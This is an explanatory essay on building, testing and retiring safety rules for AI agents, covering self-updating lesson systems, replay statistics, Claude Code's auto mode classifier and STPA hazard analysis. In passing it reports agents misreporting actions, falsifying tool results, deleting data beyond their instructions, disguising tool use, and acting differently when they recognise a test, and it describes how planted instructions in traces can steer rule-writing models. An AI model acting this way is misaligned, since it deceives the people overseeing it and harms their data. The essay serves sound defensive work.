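In *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model updates a collection of written lessons, procedures and permission guidance after each task, with no human reviewer. It first reads the task's trace and the benchmark evaluator's verdict, which it must accept as true. The changes apply from the next task.

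The lessons can be sensible, much like what an experienced engineer might have written. In one task, a user asked an agent to deal with power outages in the northern sector of a city. The agent noticed that it could not tell which grid served that sector, but restored power to one grid anyway. It also reported dispatching a maintenance team, although the system showed that it had not. The resulting lessons, which mention neither the city nor the grid, are that future agents should not change critical infrastructure while such an ambiguity remains, and should report the state they actually observe.

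Several rules are meant to keep bad lessons out. The updating model must treat everything in the trace as data, never as instructions. It may not write a lesson that teaches agents to evade a safeguard, or turn one ambiguous failure into a sweeping rule. It needs evidence from at least three tasks before it adds a new procedure. But most of these rules are only instructions in a prompt, and the automatic check on each update covers only its format. Nothing tests whether a lesson improves behaviour before agents start using it.

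Cheng and colleagues report that 14% of their system's 1,024 tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 28% when it ran without learning. The figure was 24% for *SHE* (2026), an earlier method that traces each failure to one part of the harness and makes a small edit there.

The results on unfamiliar tasks were mixed. On 200 tasks with attacks in new scenarios, learning reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero. On 100 other safety tasks, it raised them from 17% to 23%, and further training of the system's monitor on the full set of tasks only brought the figure back to 17%. A difference of six in 100 could be chance, but there is no sign that the lessons helped with these tasks. One plausible reason is that attacks resemble one another across settings more than ordinary mistakes do. Operators should therefore measure attacks and ordinary mistakes separately, since the overall average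 hides the difference.

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that corrects the output of business agents and requires an expert to approve every rule. Its only implementation processes invoices. An expert who spots a mistake describes it in ordinary language, and a model turns the description into a rule. A program then checks that the rule has the right format and matches the case in question, and finds which other cases in a sample it also matches. If it matches any of those by mistake, the model narrows the rule and tries again, up to three times. If the problem remains, the expert sees a warning. The model cannot skip these checks because they are in code.

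Further safeguards protect the rules themselves. The framework saves a backup before each change so the operator can undo it. Several people must approve changes to the agent's basic rulebook. The paper presents this as a defence against someone inserting a malicious rule.

This is a better design for safety rules than unsupervised learning, but Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues publish no measurements of how well it works. The check on other cases can miss errors. If a rule would wrongly affect 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The procedure also tends to make rules too narrow. When a rule matches another case, the model may add a supplier's name or a range of amounts to exclude that case, even if it contains the same fault. The expert should look at each extra match before the model excludes it.

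| System | Who judges the case | Who approves the rule | What the system checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | People who label traces | Nobody, unless the operator adds a review | Score on the labelled traces |
| AIR | The agent | Nobody | Nothing beyond the agent's own judgement |
| SafeCoEvo | The benchmark's evaluator | Nobody | Format |
| Agent Gym | An expert | The expert, and sometimes a manager | Format, the original case and a sample of others |

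One option between these, proposed by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, is to store what a system learns as small safety programs that pass from one round to the next and undergo an independent audit. An operator could also let a program install rules that block more, but require human approval for rules that allow more. A mistaken exception may go unnoticed until it causes harm, while a mistaken block usually means some lost work, and the people affected will complain.

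### Mistaken and manipulated feedback

All of these methods assume that each case was judged correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest using users' existing decisions to approve or reject an agent's requests as labels. This would take little extra work, but the earlier evidence on human approval suggests that such labels would be very unreliable.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that users reject 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of the rest for reasons unrelated to safety. They would reject about 31 requests, of which only one or two would be dangerous. Nearly nine in ten dangerous requests would be labeled "safe". A program that learned from these labels would mostly learn what code the users dislike, and would add exceptions for the dangerous actions the users had approved. Doing so would raise its score, because the score is based on the same labels.

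Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, address mistaken reports directly. Their method turns users' reports into general rules, but relies on a rule only when enough evidence supports it. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c),

which describes how often the rule is likely to be right. With a 5% quantile, a rule with one supporting report has a confidence of only 0.22, although it has been right every time so far. Ten supporting reports raise this to 0.76, and one contradiction lowers it again to 0.66. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.8, a rule needs 13 supporting reports and no contradictions. The operator can set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

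When similar cases have different labels, the method produces narrower rules. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. Kim and colleagues report that the method still worked well when 20% of the labels were wrong.

This approach suits frequent, minor mistakes. Near misses that could have caused serious harm are usually too rare to produce 13 reports, so an operator should investigate a single event carefully instead of waiting for that many.

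Counting reports also gives little protection against someone trying to change the rules. The formula treats each report as separate evidence, but one person with several accounts can file 13 reports as easily as one. Operators can reduce this risk by counting reports from the same person or about the same event only once, and by checking a sample of the reports against the traces.

Manipulation can also come from the material the agent reads. Hidden instructions in a web page end up in the trace, and a model that writes rules from the trace may follow them. SafeCoEvo's instruction to treat the trace as data is a reasonable precaution, but a model can fail to follow it. The agent itself can also falsify the trace, as it did with tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts. Someone should therefore check a trace against an independent log before using it to support a new exception.

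Some false labels will get through anyway, so the operator needs a way to undo their effects. SafeCoEvo stores each lesson with an identifier for the traces that support it. If a reviewer later finds that a trace or its label was false, the operator can look up every rule that relied on it. Kim and colleagues rebuild their general rules from the whole collection of reports at each update, so removing a false report also removes its influence from the next version. If the operator keeps only the finished rules, an exception that rests on a false label will stay in force because no one can trace it back to that label.

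## Testing, releasing and retiring rules

A rule can sort every recorded case correctly and still fail in use. The agent may cause the same harm in a way that nobody listed, or the rule may block legitimate work that nobody thought to include in the test cases. Testing in six stages finds most of these problems before they affect many people. The tests that take the least effort come first, and only the last stage lets the new rule block anything in real use.

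| Stage | What it catches | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | A rule that misses the event it was written for | The event recurs, or does not occur under the old rule either |
| Variants | A rule that is too narrow or too broad | An unsafe variant gets through, or the rule blocks a safe one without good reason |
| Held-out failures | Damage to protection against other failures | The new rule misses something serious that the old one caught |
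| Ordinary work | Lost productivity | Wrongful blocks or failed tasks exceed the limit |
| Silent trial | Situations in real use that the tests left out | Would-be wrongful blocks exceed the limit |
| Release to a few users | How agents and people react to a block | Agents or users start working around the rule, or a serious event occurs |

The operator should write down the limits before testing starts, because someone who has spent two weeks on a rule can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

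### From the original case to ordinary work

The first stage needs two sets of replays, one under the old rule and one under the new. If the agent behaves well in both, the test has shown nothing about the change. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports this problem in 288 sessions of Claude Code. The agent proposed no harmful action in any of them, even without the safeguard under test, so the safeguard's effect could not be measured.

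When a newer model no longer attempts the original action, a tester can still test a runtime check by passing it the recorded tool call. This takes seconds, but it does not show what the agent would try next. Testing a change to the prompt or the training requires rerunning the agent.

The variants in the second stage are like the eight actions listed earlier for the stuck processes: some are unsafe, and others are safe but look similar. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds such sets systematically by placing one operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorised. If an operator passes a rule only when it gets all four right, a rule that blocks everything will fail.

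For the third stage, the operator needs failures that are unrelated to the near miss and hidden from whoever wrote the rule. Public incidents are a good source. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) builds 69 software operations tasks from incident reports, vulnerability notices and similar documents. Each task comes with vaguely worded versions of its instructions and a fixed program that checks whether the agent kept to its target.

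Even a change that clearly helps can fail here. When Apollo retested Claude Code's strengthened classifier, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, though Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If that 2% had included the deletion of a production database, holding the release would have been right. Once someone reads the failures in a held-out set and edits the rule, those cases become ordinary variants and the operator needs new held-out cases.

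Operators often test new rules on too little ordinary work. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests found no problem. After the release, the company ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and it removed the line four days after introducing it. The line was not a safety rule, but a safety rule could go wrong in the same way.

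Losses of this size are hard to detect. If an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, an operator needs about 2,900 tasks with the rule and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 77%. Running each task both with and without the rule reduces the number needed.

### What clean replays can prove

The 3/n limit mentioned earlier for reruns comes from a short calculation. Suppose the harmful action recurs with probability p in each replay under the new rule. Then n independent replays all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

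(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean replays, the true rate could therefore still be 1%. If the dangerous situation comes up 50 times a day, that is a failure every other day. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean replays. A single failure in 300 raises it to 1.6%, and an operator who then repairs the rule has to start counting again from zero.

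Showing that a rule helps takes far fewer runs than showing that it is safe. If the agent misbehaved in 30% of replays under the old rule, nine clean replays under the new rule would have only a 4% chance of occurring if the new rule made no difference. But nine clean replays are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Other formulas give slightly different bounds. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false positives in 10,000 trials and uses the Wilson method to put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 3.84 in 10,000. The formula 3/n would give 3 in 10,000. This difference is small compared with the error from treating related runs as independent.

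#### Related runs

Ten replays of one scene share the task, the files and the wording, so an agent that behaves well in one will probably behave well in the rest. If there are m runs of each scene and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 scenes, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 replays count as about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%.

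Anthropic commissioned an evaluation with this structure from the firm Trajectory Labs, which planted hostile instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. For new scenarios, this gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 4%, because the firm tested only 72. The bound would be 0.4% if the 720 attempts were independent trials.

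#### Unfaithful replays

A replay can also differ from the original in ways that change what the agent does. A website may have new content, a file may have moved, or a jammed machine may no longer be jammed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives some of the few figures on how much such differences matter. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes the last response, has a new model write another, and counts the misbehaviour to forecast how the model will behave in use. After releasing the model, it compares the forecast with real use.

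In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Much of the gap remained, so they attribute it mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

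If replays understate a behaviour by a factor of 21, the real rate after 300 clean replays could be as high as about 21%, not 1%. That was an extreme case, but an operator cannot tell in advance which behaviour a replay will understate. The best check is to replay a model already in use and see whether it misbehaves as often in the replays as in its live logs.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, and letting a replayed agent use real ones could be dangerous. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation became convincing only when that model also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some systems. A program that compared real and simulated sessions then misidentified the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A rate of 50% would mean the program could not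 tell them apart.

#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

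It is less certain whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced a suspicion of being tested and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation and doesn't show that the suspicion caused the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated test, but still poured the liquid. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often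 remarked on being tested.

In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so those runs provide no information about how it behaves otherwise. If it recognises 80% of 300 replays, only 60 count and the bound rises to 5%. Building replays from real sessions makes them harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional evaluations.

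When an agent recognizes that it is being tested, this mainly distorts evidence about what it will attempt. A permission check gives the same result on a recorded command whether or not the agent recognized the test, which is another reason to test the safeguard separately from the agent.

### The silent trial and the first users

In a silent trial, the new rule runs on real traffic and logs what it would have blocked, while the old rule stays in force. Nobody selects the tasks, and the agent has no test to recognise. Reviewers then judge whether those blocks would have been correct. Estimating a wrongful-block rate of about 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points requires about 15,000 harmless actions.

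The log from a silent trial becomes less informative after the first action in a session that the rule would have blocked, because a real block would have changed what the agent did next. A silent trial also leaves the hazard in place, so after a near miss that could have been severe, the operator should first remove the access or require approval, and lift that temporary measure only when the tested rule takes effect. A new line in a prompt cannot be tested silently, because it has no effect unless the agent reads it.

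The final stage is to turn the rule on for a small share of users. If agents take a million actions a day and 1% of them fall under the new rule, a 0.4% wrongful-block rate produces about 40 wrongful blocks a day. A rate twice as high would be obvious within a day. But a dangerous event that happens once in a million actions would appear in this group only about once in 100 days. A small release therefore reveals common annoyances quickly but provides little evidence about rare harm.

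Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 also show why operators should release one change at a time. Three changes affected different users on different schedules, and together they looked from outside like a general decline in quality. One introduced a bug that made the agent discard its earlier reasoning. The bug got through human and automated reviews and the company's own use of the product, and an unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, longer trial periods for risky changes and more internal use of the public version. Operators should also record the rule version in every trace, so that investigators can separate the effects of overlapping changes.

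Every release needs a fallback plan. If a tightened rule has to be withdrawn, restoring the old one brings back the hazard that prompted the change, so it is safer to require human approval or remove the agent's access until someone has repaired the new version.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the best documented example of a safeguard that grew out of a log of near misses and incidents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent deleted branches of a shared code project after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager, because the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted. Users were approving 93% of permission requests when Anthropic published its engineering post, and the share later rose to the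 97% mentioned above.

The harness allows some actions without review, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. A classifier reviews the rest. Anthropic tested the whole system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic staff's real sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real overeager actions that staff had refused or someone had flagged later | 52 | Missed 17% |
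| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

At a million harmless actions a day, a false positive rate of 0.4% means 4,000 wrongful blocks, or one every 22 seconds. Given the uncertainty in the sample, the number could be anywhere from about 2,900 to 5,400. If blocks were spread randomly, a session of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Most cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. But if one in ten took three minutes of somebody's time, people would lose 20 hours a day.

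The 17% miss rate comes from a weaker test than the third stage requires. Anthropic tuned the first part of the classifier on the same 52 actions, so they were not held out. The 52 also include only actions that somebody noticed.

The 0.4% depends heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the stress test behind the 81% miss rate mentioned earlier, which used requests that left the target or scale of the action unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37% were edits to project files, which bypass the classifier. The classifier checked the other 160, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. An operator whose users often give vague instructions should expect error rates between these and Anthropic's.

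Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic released auto mode in steps. It began as a research preview on one plan for teams, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced. In August Anthropic made it the default for individuals and small teams, while large companies still had to opt in. A later version made it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Administrators can still turn it off for their whole organisation.

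### How rule sets decay

Operators have a reason to add a rule after each near miss but seldom have a reason to remove one, so rules accumulate and start to conflict. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, too many for a person to compare by eye. The framework that Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues built for business agents checks each new rule for duplicate names, clashing priorities and overlapping scope before saving it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a forgotten one can override a newer rule without anyone understanding why.

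Exceptions to rules also accumulate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allow a whole programming language, which in effect allows any command. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is running. The risk from narrow exceptions adds up too. If each of 30 has an independent 2% chance of letting something dangerous through, there is a 45% chance that at least one does.

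Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, weakens rules that rely on human approval. Some people don't see the requests at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. One response is to ask less often. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a system that treats a 95% approval rate as a sign that a user wants fewer check-ins. It then skips the review of low-risk plans but keeps its blocks on security-sensitive files. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of requests, which is high enough to get fewer check-ins under this system. But users may approve that often only because they aren't reading the requests, so a high approval rate should never automatically loosen a safety rule.

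It is better to show reviewers a short report of what a command would change. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) first runs each command in a sandbox, then gives the approver, in this case a model, a report of what changed. In one task, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request, but the approver that saw the file's contents had been overwritten blocked it. The median report was under one kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace, so a person could read it too.

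Rules can also outlast the model they were written for. Anthropic introduced its 25-word limit because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the limit made the older Opus 4.6 perform worse too. The company now restricts such instructions to the model they target. A check that matches the way one model usually writes a command may miss the same command when a newer model writes it differently.

Other rules were never enforced. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into instruction files for Claude Code. A classifier found a matching built-in control for 16.6% of them, but only about a third of those matches agreed with human labels, so the true share is probably below 10%. A review should identify which rules have a safeguard behind them and which depend entirely on the agent following them.

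### Keeping rules in order

Each rule needs a short record. For the stuck processes it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may kill only processes that its own session started |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the shared machines |
| Reason | A command that would have killed every process within the agent's permissions, with a link to the trace |
| Tests | The original command, its variants and the replay environment |
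| Last tested on | The model and harness versions |
| Exceptions | A process that the user names, with the approver and an expiry date |
| Review date | Six months away, or the next model change if sooner |
| Remove when | Each agent runs under an account that cannot affect anyone else's processes |

A rule's owner should be a person with authority to change it, and someone else should take over the rule when that person leaves. With a version history, the operator can restore an earlier version of the rule, and investigators can see which version was in force during an event.

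Whenever the model changes, the operator should repeat the first four stages both with and without the rule. The runs without it show whether the rule still has any effect. Anthropic now does something similar with Claude Code's prompt, removing one line at a time to measure each line's effect on each model.

An operator can remove a rule when the agent no longer has the access the rule limits, or when another safeguard blocks all the rule's test cases with the rule off. An operator should replace a rule that does more harm than good once a narrower one has passed the tests. If a new model stops attempting the action, that is a weaker reason to remove the rule, because the next model may start again. In that case, it makes sense to disable the rule but keep its tests and run them on each later model.

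Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose reviewing rules that have not matched any case for a set period, though they have not built this yet. Such reviews are a sensible way to tidy rules for invoices, but a lack of matches is poor evidence that a safety rule is unnecessary. If a danger arises once every two years on average, a rule against it has an 88% chance of going 90 days without a match.

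### Who may tighten and who may loosen

The owner or the engineer on call should be able to tighten a rule immediately without anyone else's approval, because a mistaken tightening is easier to notice than a mistaken loosening. The change should expire after a week unless a second person confirms it, because emergency rules tend to be broad. A badly chosen one can stop an agent from shutting down a runaway process or drive users to switch the checks off. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a guide to automated software release, notes the same tension between requiring approval and releasing urgent fixes quickly.

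Loosening a rule should require every stage that applies and approval from two people, at least one of them from outside the team whose work the rule slows down. The operator can check whether an edit loosens a rule by running the old and new versions on past tool calls. If any call changes from blocked to allowed, the edit counts as loosening, even if it also blocks something new.

Neither the agent nor the material it works on should determine what the agent is allowed to do. In Claude Code, a settings file inside a project cannot turn on auto mode or turn off the permission checks, so the project's author cannot loosen the user's rules. GitHub's Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own code changes, and *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found no setting that would let it. Anthropic also specifies actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that auto mode should refuse even if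 the user asks. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A change can receive two approvals without two people having thought about it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology start-up where every code change needed approval from an account other than its author's. Agents ran scripts that made this approval routine. In a typical example, a 922-line change received its approval and passed its automatic check, and the lead account merged it 0.7 minutes later. For a loosened safety rule, the second approver should have to write down which previously blocked actions the agent may now take and why each is acceptable.

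## Working out possible failures by hazard analysis

The rules discussed so far responded to something an agent had done. An operator can also start from a description of the system and work out what could go wrong before anything does. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence call this hazard analysis, and it is most useful before the system is built.

Some accidents happen without any part breaking, so it isn't enough to list the parts and ask how each might break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal whenever the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although it and the sensors were both working as designed. Similarly,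 the agent that tried to kill every process on OpenAI's machine had permission to do so, and the harness was right to pass on its command.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person, team, program or agent that gives commands and receives feedback. The analysis produces six outputs in sequence.

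1. Losses. The people with a stake in the system, including outsiders, name what they cannot accept losing, such as lives, data or money.
2. Hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. This is narrower than the definition used so far. A deletion tool that runs without confirmation would count as a cause, and the hazard would be that needed data has no recoverable copy. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards and naming no component in them, because doing so makes other causes easy to overlook.
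3. The control structure. Analysts draw every controller, with its commands pointing down and its feedback pointing up. The drawing alone can expose a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two that can give conflicting commands.
4. Unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous in each of four forms: not given when needed, given when harmful, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopped too soon or continued too long.
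5. Causal scenarios. Analysts explain how each unsafe control action could come about.
6. Constraints. Analysts turn each unsafe control action around into a rule. "The agent deletes the only copy" becomes "the agent must not delete the only copy".

Leveson and Thomas call the four forms provably complete. That holds for the commands on the list, but analysts can still leave a command off the list or fail to imagine the circumstances that make a listed one dangerous. An entry must describe the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes about them, because mistaken beliefs belong in the scenarios. Analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard already covers it, since the safeguard may fail.

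The scenarios take the most thought. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, its decision process is flawed, it received an unsafe command from another controller, or its model of the situation is wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed reading drop briefly to zero during landing. The brake software interprets this as the aircraft having stopped, so it does not brake. Analysts must also consider how a correct command could fail to take effect.

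### An agent that deletes cloud storage

Suppose a company uses an agent to cut its storage bill by deleting files that nobody needs. The user sets the task and approves deletions, and the harness checks each call. The storage service keeps deleted files for seven days and then purges them permanently. A monitor reads the trace and can pause the session.

The company wants to avoid losing data that someone needs, paying a penalty for keeping personal data too long, and interrupting its customers' service. These losses lead to three hazards:

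- H1: data that someone needs has no recoverable copy.
- H2: personal data remains in storage after its legal deadline.
- H3: a running service cannot reach data that it uses.

Drawing the control structure shows that no controller receives feedback about who still reads a file. The agent sees the names, sizes and dates of files, and the user sees the agent's request.

The table takes one command from each controller.

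| Controller and command | Not given when needed | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: approve a deletion | Ignores a request to delete expired personal data (H2) | Approves deleting files that another team uses (H1, H3) | Approves before the agent has finished its list (H1) | Leaves an approval in force after the task changes (H1) |
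| Harness: block a call | Lets through a deletion outside the project (H1) | Blocks a call to restore a file (H1, H3) | Blocks halfway through a set of linked files (H3) | Lifts a block before staff finish investigating (H1) |
| Agent: delete files | Leaves expired personal data in place (H2) | Deletes the only copy (H1) | Deletes the original before checking the copy (H1) | Continues after the user narrows the task (H1) |
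| Storage service: purge deleted files | Keeps expired personal data recoverable (H2) | Purges files that someone has asked to restore (H1) | Purges before anyone needs the file again (H1) | Continues a bulk purge after the user cancels it (H1) |
| Monitor: pause the session | Misses a run of unusual deletions (H1) | Pauses after the agent deletes a file but before it writes the replacement (H3) | Pauses after the last deletion (H1) | Ends the pause before anyone reads the alert (H1) |

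Five rules follow from the drawing, the table and the scenarios behind it.

1. The agent must write a copy or replacement, and the harness must open it, before the agent deletes the old file. An agent might otherwise assume that its copy command had worked. The rule also makes it safe for the monitor to pause the session at any moment.
2. An approval covers only the files listed in the request, and it lapses if the list or the task changes.
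3. A pause must also cancel deletions that are waiting at the storage service. Otherwise the monitor could pause the agent correctly while a bulk deletion continued.
4. The harness must look up when someone last read each file and include the date in the approval request.
5. Every file that the agent deletes must stay recoverable for at least 35 days, whatever anyone does to the settings in the meantime.

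Checking actions one at a time would not reveal the need for the last rule. Suppose the recovery period is already 35 days. Deleting old files looks safe because anyone can restore them. Shortening the recovery period to one day saves money and also looks safe, because it affects no file in use. But if the service applies the new period to files already deleted, the two actions together destroy those files within a day. The actions may come from different sessions, in which case a monitor that reads one trace at a time would also miss the combination.

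The 35-day figure comes from asking when people would notice a mistake. If a program reads a file once every 30 days and the agent deletes it at a random point in that cycle, there is only a 23% chance that anyone will notice the deletion within a seven-day recovery period.

The rule also conflicts with H2. If the law counts a recoverable copy as data the company still keeps, the agent must delete personal data 35 days before the deadline. Analysts can resolve such conflicts on paper, before an agent receives contradictory instructions.

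The PocketOS deletion described earlier belongs in the cell for deleting the only copy, because the agent removed the backups along with the database. The incident suggests a sixth rule: no credential that can delete data may also delete that data's backups.

Even this small example has 20 cells. An agent with 30 tools would have 120 cells of its own, and each could hold several entries. Every entry traces back to a loss, so analysts can start with the worst losses and stop when the remaining losses no longer justify the work.

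### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) work upwards from the system's components. They state what each one does and list how it could fail, why, and with what effect. In the storage example, the monitor might stop receiving traces because a disk is full, leaving nobody to pause a bad session. FMEA suits such breakdowns well. But engineers using it usually consider one cause at a time, so they are less likely to find the problem with the recovery period, where nothing has broken.

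Engineers then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number. With scales from 1 to 5, it runs from 1 to 125. Two lines show how it can mislead:

Deletes the only copy of a customer database: 5 × 1 × 3 = 15

Leaves temporary files behind: 1 × 5 × 4 = 20

An engineer who followed these numbers would deal with the temporary files first. Multiplying the scores treats a 5 as five times a 1, but the scores only rank failures. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a frequency scale on which a 1 means 0.01% and a 5 means 50%, which is 5,000 times as often. If losing the database costs $10 million and clearing up the files costs $2, the expected costs are $1,000 for the database and $1 for the files.

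Engineers also have to check which way each scale runs. A high detection score normally means a failure is hard to detect, but Sulaman and colleagues give high scores to failures that are easy to detect. Multiplying the scores together then moves hard-to-detect failures down the list. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the other two scores only to break ties.

### Applications to language-model agents

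*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the agent needs all three tools for its job.

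The user's interest in privacy leads Doshi and colleagues to a rule that an email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient. The attendees' interest in timely news leads to another, that the agent must email everyone attending after it changes an event. The researchers sort rules into those that forbid an action, require it, permit it without asking, or make the user confirm it. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules for permissions but none that require an action, so its permission rules cannot deal with a needed command that the agent fails to give.

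The researchers checked their rules with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found leaks. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules work in the model, but in real use they also depend on someone correctly labelling the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

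Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA by hand to a written scenario about a research agent inside an AI company. He concludes that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. His analysis lists 18 hazards, well above the limit Leveson and Thomas suggest. He proposes that language models do more of the work.

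*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents software in which a model helps complete the analysis and each requirement is linked to the hazard and loss behind it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind, treating the model, the layer that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. It produced 21 principles for the analysis that the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, each tied to the code that enforces it. These counts do not measure how many real hazards the tool finds in other systems.

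An operator could test a hazard analysis tool by giving it a description of a system as it stood before a known incident, then checking whether the tool lists the failure behind the incident and how many of its other entries are wrong. The incident should be unpublished, because a model may otherwise reproduce it from its training data.

#### Lists of known failures

A taxonomy gives analysts a list of failures to look for, so they do not have to derive every one. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) described the taxonomy as a first iteration. Microsoft built it from interviews, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience.

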